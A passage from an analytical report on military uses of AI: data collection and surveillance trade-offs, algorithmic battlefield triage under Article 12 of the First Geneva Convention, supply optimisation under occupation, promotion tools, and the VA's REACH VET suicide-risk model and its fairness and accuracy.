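Protecting a small group from errors as reliably as a large one requires much more intrusion into the small group's lives. Confirming that a system's false positive rate is below 0.5 per cent for each group means testing it on about 600 known civilians from each. In a district with a majority of 98,000 and a minority of 2,000, that is 0.6 per cent of the majority but more than a quarter of the minority.

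One response is that life matters more than privacy. A family may die if a system overlooks it, so its members would presumably rather have the army know about them. This argument is persuasive if the data are only used to protect people. But the same records can make people suspects, because a tool that flags individuals can only flag those it has data on. Suppose an army has phone records for a fifth of a district of 100,000 people, nearly all civilians, and then extends collection to everyone. The additional records halve the tool's error rate.

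| | Partial records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in the data | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.5% |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 200 | 500 |

The tool is now more accurate and more representative, but it endangers 300 more civilians. The lower error rate alone does not justify the wider collection, though an army could still defend it if it found many more fighters or used the time saved to check each name.

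Counting civilians near a target differs from mass surveillance because planners need to know how many people are in a building, not who they are. Household surveys, ordinary satellite pictures and totals without names can provide much of this information. A strict ban on mass surveillance could still hinder such counts. Wittes warns that Anthropic's limit might stop Claude from analysing where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing, although the analysis could save them. Such an analysis could also save foreigners, so a limit that covered them would need an exception for estimating civilian harm.

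That exception would be safe only if only people who protect civilians controlled the data. An outside body could hold the records, give planners only the totals, and delete the individual records by a fixed date. In Afghanistan, early deletion would have left less data for the Taliban to find. Even totals carry some risk, since a map of where people sleep would also help an army that wanted to attack them.

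To collect speech in a dialect, developers can pay speakers in safer countries to record conversations instead of using intercepted calls. These speakers can refuse, unlike a villager at a checkpoint, but their speech may lack wartime slang. Volunteers elsewhere can also provide images of people in wheelchairs, though not of the homes and clothing of a small minority in one valley.

Sometimes an army can't get good enough data without watching most of a community. It can then decide not to use the tool on individuals there. Most of SIPRI's experts took a similar view of autonomous weapons, which they would keep out of populated areas because representative data are harder to obtain the more an environment changes. Without the tool, the army would have to rely on analysts, and if they don't speak the local language, civilians might be no safer. But hiring local interpreters would help those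 analysts without requiring the army to record everyone's calls.

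## Medical triage, supplies and personnel decisions

Intelligence agencies mostly use software to pick out people they may watch or an army may attack. Armed forces have also begun to test or use software to choose whom to treat, supply and promote. In these choices, the people the software overlooks usually suffer most.

### The order of treatment

Triage means deciding which patients to treat first when there are too many to treat at once. IHL has an explicit rule for this. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. The *Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* discusses the matching provision for people wounded or shipwrecked at sea. The ICRC states that nationality does not justify priority. Customary law applies the same principle to wounded civilians.

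The rule allows for medical judgement. After a large attack, doctors may pass over someone who would probably die anyway in order to save two others, because the chance that treatment will work is also a medical reason, unlike the patient's rank or guilt.

Armies limit the effect of this rule by deciding who becomes a patient. In Iraq and Afghanistan, coalition hospitals generally admitted local civilians only if their life, limbs or eyesight were in danger or coalition forces had injured them. Such rules have a practical defence, because a field hospital full of civilians with long-term illnesses can't take the next casualties, and an army does not have to run a general health service wherever it fights. But a farmer and a soldier with the same wound may get very different care if the hospital admits the soldier and sends the farmer to a clinic without a surgeon. An army cannot use eligibility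 rules to turn away a wounded prisoner, because IHL obliges it to care for the wounded in its power as far as practicable.

Reverse triage, in which doctors treat the lightly wounded first because they can soon fight again, is harder to reconcile with Article 12. Medical ethicists often cite the American army in North Africa in 1943, which reportedly gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with venereal disease before soldiers with infected wounds. Supporters argue that a soldier who returns to the line may save other lives. That is a military reason, so the article's plain wording rules it out even among patients from the same army. Software trained on the records of a hospital that practiced reverse triage would learn to put the lightly wounded first.

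### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded the main public work on algorithms for battlefield triage. DARPA (2022) planned its In the Moment programme to last three and a half years, with a first phase on triage in small units and a second on mass casualties. Because experts often disagree about hard cases, the programme's researchers try to measure the traits of people trusted to make such decisions, and to build algorithms that decide in the same way. According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), the agency also wanted an "alignment score" to show how closely an algorithm matches a person, as a basis for trusting the algorithm. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measured human traits, Kitware and Parallax built the algorithms, and CACI ran the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

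*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents the programme's first triage dataset. Cognitive scientists wrote its 62 scenarios, each designed to test one of six traits.

| Trait | What a high setting means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules without making exceptions | 3 |
| Fairness | Value nobody more for their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
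| Risk aversion | Prefer outcomes that vary less | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keep treating the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who acted well or did not cause their own injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Save the most people | 21 |

In one scenario, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded man when it learns that he is a robber and that the shop clerk he shot is just as badly hurt. The ambulance has room for only one patient. When the researchers told the model Llama 2 to value continuing care, it answered that the crew should keep the robber aboard and should not judge who deserves treatment.

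The researchers first gave four small open models the scenarios without further instructions. They then added a prompt that defined a trait and told the model to show a high or low level of it. In a third version, they asked each question ten times, five with the intended prompt and five with its opposite. An answer gained a vote each time the model chose it under the intended prompt and lost one each time under the opposite prompt.

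The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, initially matched the high setting in 49.4 per cent of cases and the low setting in 50.6 per cent, which is close to chance. Prompts raised these figures to 79.6 and 76.1 per cent, and the voting method raised them to 83.0 and 86.4 per cent. Another model, Falcon 7B, hardly improved. The models are very old, and with only six fairness scenarios, a single answer can change the result for that trait by 17 percentage points. The paper's main text lists utilitarianism and risk aversion as the hardest traits to instil, but its appendix lists fairness.

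The high score for low settings matters as much as the other score. Low fairness in this dataset can mean favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status, so an algorithm that follows every setting well will also follow an unlawful one. The fairness and moral desert settings also conflict, because fairness rules out weighing a patient's past actions and moral desert requires it.

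Later work reused these traits. *ALIGN* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model doing military triage to emphasise "rewarding moral deservingness", and another that instructs it to consider medical urgency or other factors unrelated to a patient's conduct. Following the first instruction in a real field hospital would break Article 12, which requires that soldiers be treated according to their wounds, whatever they have done. *DecisionFlow* (2025) begins its definition of low fairness with criteria that "reflect the unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine, so an officer could easily read low fairness as a sensible setting for a war zone.

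### Trust from medics

The programme also tested its algorithms on people. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured participants' tendencies to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour patients from their own unit, protect themselves, and search for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. These measurements predicted whom participants treated first in a virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that they capture more than opinions about hypothetical cases.

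Participants then saw decisions by several algorithms, some matched to their own tendencies and others not. They trusted an algorithm more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the matched algorithm and an ordinary one, they preferred to delegate to the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

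These results show that medics like an algorithm that decides as they would, but they do not show that its decisions are right. A medic who treats his own unit first will get a matched algorithm that does the same, and his trust in it does not make that order of treatment lawful. The researchers could reply that favouritism exists anyway, and that measuring it is the first step towards controlling it. That is a good reason to give the measurements to people who train medics, but a poor reason to copy the favouritism into software.

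Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a second phase of the programme, begun in April 2025, that extends the work to cybersecurity and moves towards more delegation. The aim is "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which nobody has to approve each decision.

### An enemy, a civilian and an ally

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between these settings. A field hospital has one surgeon and three patients who each need an hour-long operation.

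| Patient | Injury | Surgery must start within |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier | Internal bleeding | 30 minutes, to save his life |
| Civilian | Abdominal wound | 2 hours, to save her life |
| Allied soldier | Deep cut to the hand | 6 hours, to save the hand |

If the surgeon treats the patients in order of urgency, everyone survives and the ally keeps his hand. An algorithm that favours soldiers who can return to duty puts the ally first, and the enemy dies while the surgeon is operating on him. An algorithm that rewards merit puts the civilian first because she did nothing to cause the fighting, and the enemy again dies waiting. An eligibility rule could send the civilian elsewhere, and she would die if the nearest other surgeon is three hours away.

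Setting favouritism to zero can still put the wrong patient first. In Kitware's method, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses a trait, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to a target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets these targets between zero and one. Suppose an enemy soldier is bleeding to death and an allied soldier has a hand injury. The model rates operating on the ally first at 0.9 for favouring one's own side, operating on a civilian first at 0.4, and operating on the enemy first at 0.1. A target of 0.8, copied from a loyal medic, selects the ally. A target of zero selects the enemy, who needs surgery most urgently. But if the two soldiers' wounds were swapped and the ratings stayed the same, a target of zero would still select the enemy, and the ally would bleed to death during the hand surgery.

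An impartial system would rank patients by medical need and never receive information about which side they are on. Developers could test it by swapping the patients' uniforms while keeping their wounds the same. If the ranking changes, the system is using something other than medical need.

If the enemy and the ally have equally urgent wounds and equal chances of survival, there is no medical reason to treat one first. The surgeon would have to use a neutral method, such as the order of arrival or a draw. Many people would choose the ally, since soldiers accept danger partly because they expect their own medics to save them, but that is not a valid reason for priority under Article 12.

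Even a purely medical ranking involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) measured this judgement in current models doing emergency triage. If a model refers patients for urgent care once it estimates a 10 per cent chance of an emergency, it treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The models' default ratios varied substantially, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them. When researchers asked for a particular ratio across 1,248 case variants, GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed it closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the requested direction but not as far as asked, especially when the requested ratio was extreme.

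On a battlefield, an unnecessary referral can mean sending a helicopter crew under fire for someone who could have waited. Military doctors might therefore want a different ratio from a city hospital's, and they would have to check that the model applied it.

### Food and medicine under occupation

The law also limits how an army distributes supplies in territory it occupies. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power must ensure food and medical supplies for the population as far as its means allow, and bring them in if local resources are inadequate. It may requisition local food and medicine only for its occupation forces and administrators, and only after taking civilians' needs into account. If the population still lacks supplies, the occupying power must agree to outside relief. An army that does not occupy an area generally has to let impartial relief through, but does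 not have to provide the supplies itself.

Logistics staff can use an optimiser to search for the distribution of supplies that scores highest on a formula. In a hypothetical example, an occupying army has 800 courses of antibiotics, and its formula counts only the days of duty that each course restores.

| Patients | Number | Deaths without treatment | Duty days gained per course |
|---|---|---|---|
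| Soldiers with minor infections | 400 | 0 | 5 |
| Severely wounded soldiers | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Severely wounded prisoners | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Civilians with serious infections | 650 | 200 | 0 |

The optimiser gives 400 courses to the soldiers with minor infections and gains 2,000 duty days. Nobody else on the list can return to duty, so it keeps the other 400 courses in the warehouse for future cases, and 260 people die. If the army instead gave all 800 courses to the severely ill, it would lose the 2,000 duty days and nobody on the list would die. The formula harms the army's own wounded as well as foreigners, so comparing soldiers by sex or ethnicity would miss most of the problem.

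Adding lives to the formula helps, but how much depends on the weight they are given. Saving one civilian takes 3.25 courses, which would restore about 16 duty days if they went to soldiers. If the army values a civilian's life at less than about 16 duty days, the optimiser will still treat soldiers' minor infections before some civilians' serious ones. It would be safer to require every plan to meet the needs of the severely ill as far as stocks allow, and to let the software maximise readiness with what is left.

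The army has a reasonable argument for holding some stock back, because a battle next week may produce casualties who need it more. Planners should enter this as a forecast of medical need, with an estimate of how many wounded they expect. They also need to record requisitioned medicine separately in the database, or the optimiser will count a town's pharmacy stock as the army's own. If local clinics cannot report their patients, the software's estimate of civilian need will be far too low. Armed forces have published almost nothing about how their supply software handles these choices, so it is unclear how common such errors are.

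### Promotions and predictions about staff

When it explained its "equitable" principle, the Defense Innovation Board warned that software trained on past promotions could repeat the bias in them and so fail the people it was supposed to help. It cited the precedent of Amazon, which abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that favoured men. The tool had been trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men.

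Many of the groups such a tool could disadvantage are specific to military life. A drone pilot may fight every day from a base at home and have no deployments on record. A reservist serves part-time and has fewer evaluation reports than a full-time officer. Marks also depend on the unit. If two commanders each have 20 equally good captains, and one gives top marks to 10 while the other gives them to 4, a tool that relies on those marks will prefer the first commander's officers. The bounty for biased chatbots counted military status as a protected trait, but that covers bias against soldiers as a group, not bias against reservists relative to full-time officers.

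These traits can also stand in for protected ones. The United States did not open all combat jobs to women until the mid-2010s, so a tool that rewards long experience in ground combat will rank many senior women lower for lacking experience they were not allowed to get.

Armies have good reasons to consider some of a candidate's career history. Someone who will command an infantry battalion should know how infantry fights, so preferring an infantry officer to a dentist for that post is not unfair to the dentist. The same preference makes much less sense for a post in cyber defence. A promotion board can ask whether each criterion predicts performance in the particular post and whether all candidates had a fair chance to meet it.

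Predictions about misconduct raise another problem. The Defense Innovation Board pointed out that a model's output could lead superiors to treat staff unfairly even when those staff have done nothing forbidden or undesirable. A commander might, for example, quietly pass over everyone the model flags. When misconduct is rare, most of those people can be flagged wrongly, as in a search for rare fighters. If 50 of 100,000 staff will leak secrets, a tool that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will list 45 leakers and about 1,000 innocent people.

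Staff agree to more monitoring than most employees do, for example when they fill in security clearance forms. The Board concluded that they can still expect some privacy, though less than other people. It recommended telling them when personal data will expire and limiting who can see it.

There is little public evidence on the tools now in use. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* (Vergun) lists recruiting, retention and promotion among military uses of AI, so the Political Declaration's promise to minimise unintended bias covers them. Salesforce said in August 2026 that the Pentagon and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). This is a supplier's claim about administrative work, and it doesn't show that software chooses whom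 to promote. But administrative errors can also affect careers, for instance if an agent fails to add an award to an officer's file before a promotion board meets.

### The veterans' suicide-risk model

The evidence is much better for REACH VET, a statistical model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used since 2017 to scan patients' records every month for signs of suicide risk. According to McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, it identifies the 0.1 per cent of patients at highest risk in each facility. A coordinator then notifies each veteran's doctor or therapist, who reviews their care and contacts them.

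For *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (The Markup, 2024), the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project examined the algorithm's 61 variables. Being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" raised a veteran's score, but the algorithm gave no such preference to any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to the VA. The department's suicide prevention director said that officials had considered it, but that it was not among the strongest predictors.

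The model may be unfair even if that is true. Women are about 9 per cent of the VA's patients, so a factor that predicts risk well among women can add little to the model's average accuracy. Men do have the higher suicide rate, so an accurate model should flag a higher proportion of men than of women. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the share of at-risk women the model finds with the share of at-risk men. The department declined to give the reporters data on the veterans it had flagged.

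*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) tested the original model on records from five months of 2018. The table shows monthly averages for about 6.3 million patients, of whom the model would have flagged about 6,300.

| | Suicides | Suicides and attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
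| Share of flagged patients affected | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases the model missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Such low precision would be indefensible in targeting, but here a false alarm leads to a review of someone's care. The missed suicides are more serious. The model performed somewhat better for veterans in contact with the criminal justice system, who made up 0.8 per cent of patients and 11.8 per cent of those flagged, but it still missed most of their suicides. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes an attempt to improve the model for this group. Retraining would add about five more of these veterans to the programme each month, but it did not help the model predict deaths.

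The programme seems to help the people it reaches. McCarthy reports more completed appointments and fewer recorded suicide attempts, though two evaluations found no significant effect on deaths. Only about 7 per cent of the people in the first evaluation were women, so it provides little evidence on whether the programme works as well for them as for men.

Setting the cut-off separately at each facility creates an inequality unrelated to sex or race. Two facilities with 50,000 patients each will both flag 50. If one serves a much higher-risk population, its 60th-ranked patient may be in greater danger than the other's 10th-ranked patient and still not be flagged. Facility-level cut-offs spread the work evenly among coordinators, but a national cut-off would treat patients with the same score alike.

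Disabled American Veterans warned that the VA's suicide risk model took retired male service members as its baseline, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). The Markup (2024) reported that Senator Jon Tester had introduced a bill to force an overhaul. The VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and removes race and ethnicity.

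The additions respond to the criticism, but removing race is less certain to help. If members of one ethnic group face a higher risk for reasons their medical records don't capture, a model that leaves out race will miss more of them. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises a study of the new version, which used 650 predictors and data on more than seven million veterans. It describes the model's performance as equitable across demographic groups, but doesn't give error rates for men and women, so readers can't check this for sex. Harris and colleagues' figures apply only to the old version.

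There is less research on people still serving. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) tested a civilian model on active-duty sailors and retrained it with military data. *Improving explainability of post separation suicide attempt* (2025) predicted attempts by soldiers after they left the Army. Its model ranked a person who made an attempt above one who did not about 85 per cent of the time in the first year, and 77 per cent in the second and third years. *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans* (2025), a review, describes the research as fragmented.

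The same kind of flag can also harm serving soldiers. A veteran who gets an unnecessary call loses a few minutes, but a pilot whose commander sees a high risk score may lose permission to fly. Soldiers who fear this may stop telling doctors the truth, which would make the model less accurate and leave them without help. To get honest medical records, an armed force has to withhold risk scores from promotion boards and limit what commanders learn to what they need to keep someone safe.

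### Redress for staff and veterans

The Defense Innovation Board recommended giving staff a way to dispute these tools' evaluations. American service members can already ask a board to correct errors in their military records, and an officer whom a promotion board passed over because of a serious mistake can sometimes have a special board reconsider the decision.

These procedures help only people who know that something went wrong. The VA's inventory lists 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). The department rates 215 uses as high-impact. Veterans may not know when AI is involved (Oliverio, 2026, *VA uses hundreds of AI systems*). An officer who learns only that the board did not select her cannot tell whether software counted her reserve years as a gap in her career. She would need to know that the board was using a tool,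 what data the tool had about her and how that data affected her ranking, early enough for someone to correct her file before the board met.

A veteran whom REACH VET misses has even less to appeal against, because they just don't get a call. Only an audit of the whole system can find such people, by checking which groups had the most suicides and suicide attempts among patients REACH VET did not flag.

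Promotion errors need the same kind of audit, since a successful appeal usually helps only the person who brought it. If a tool ranked 300 reservists too low because they had fewer reports, and one of them wins her appeal, the service can reconsider her file without changing the other 299 rankings. To correct the error for everyone, the service would have to fix the tool, rank all the candidates again and reopen the cases of those who should have been selected.
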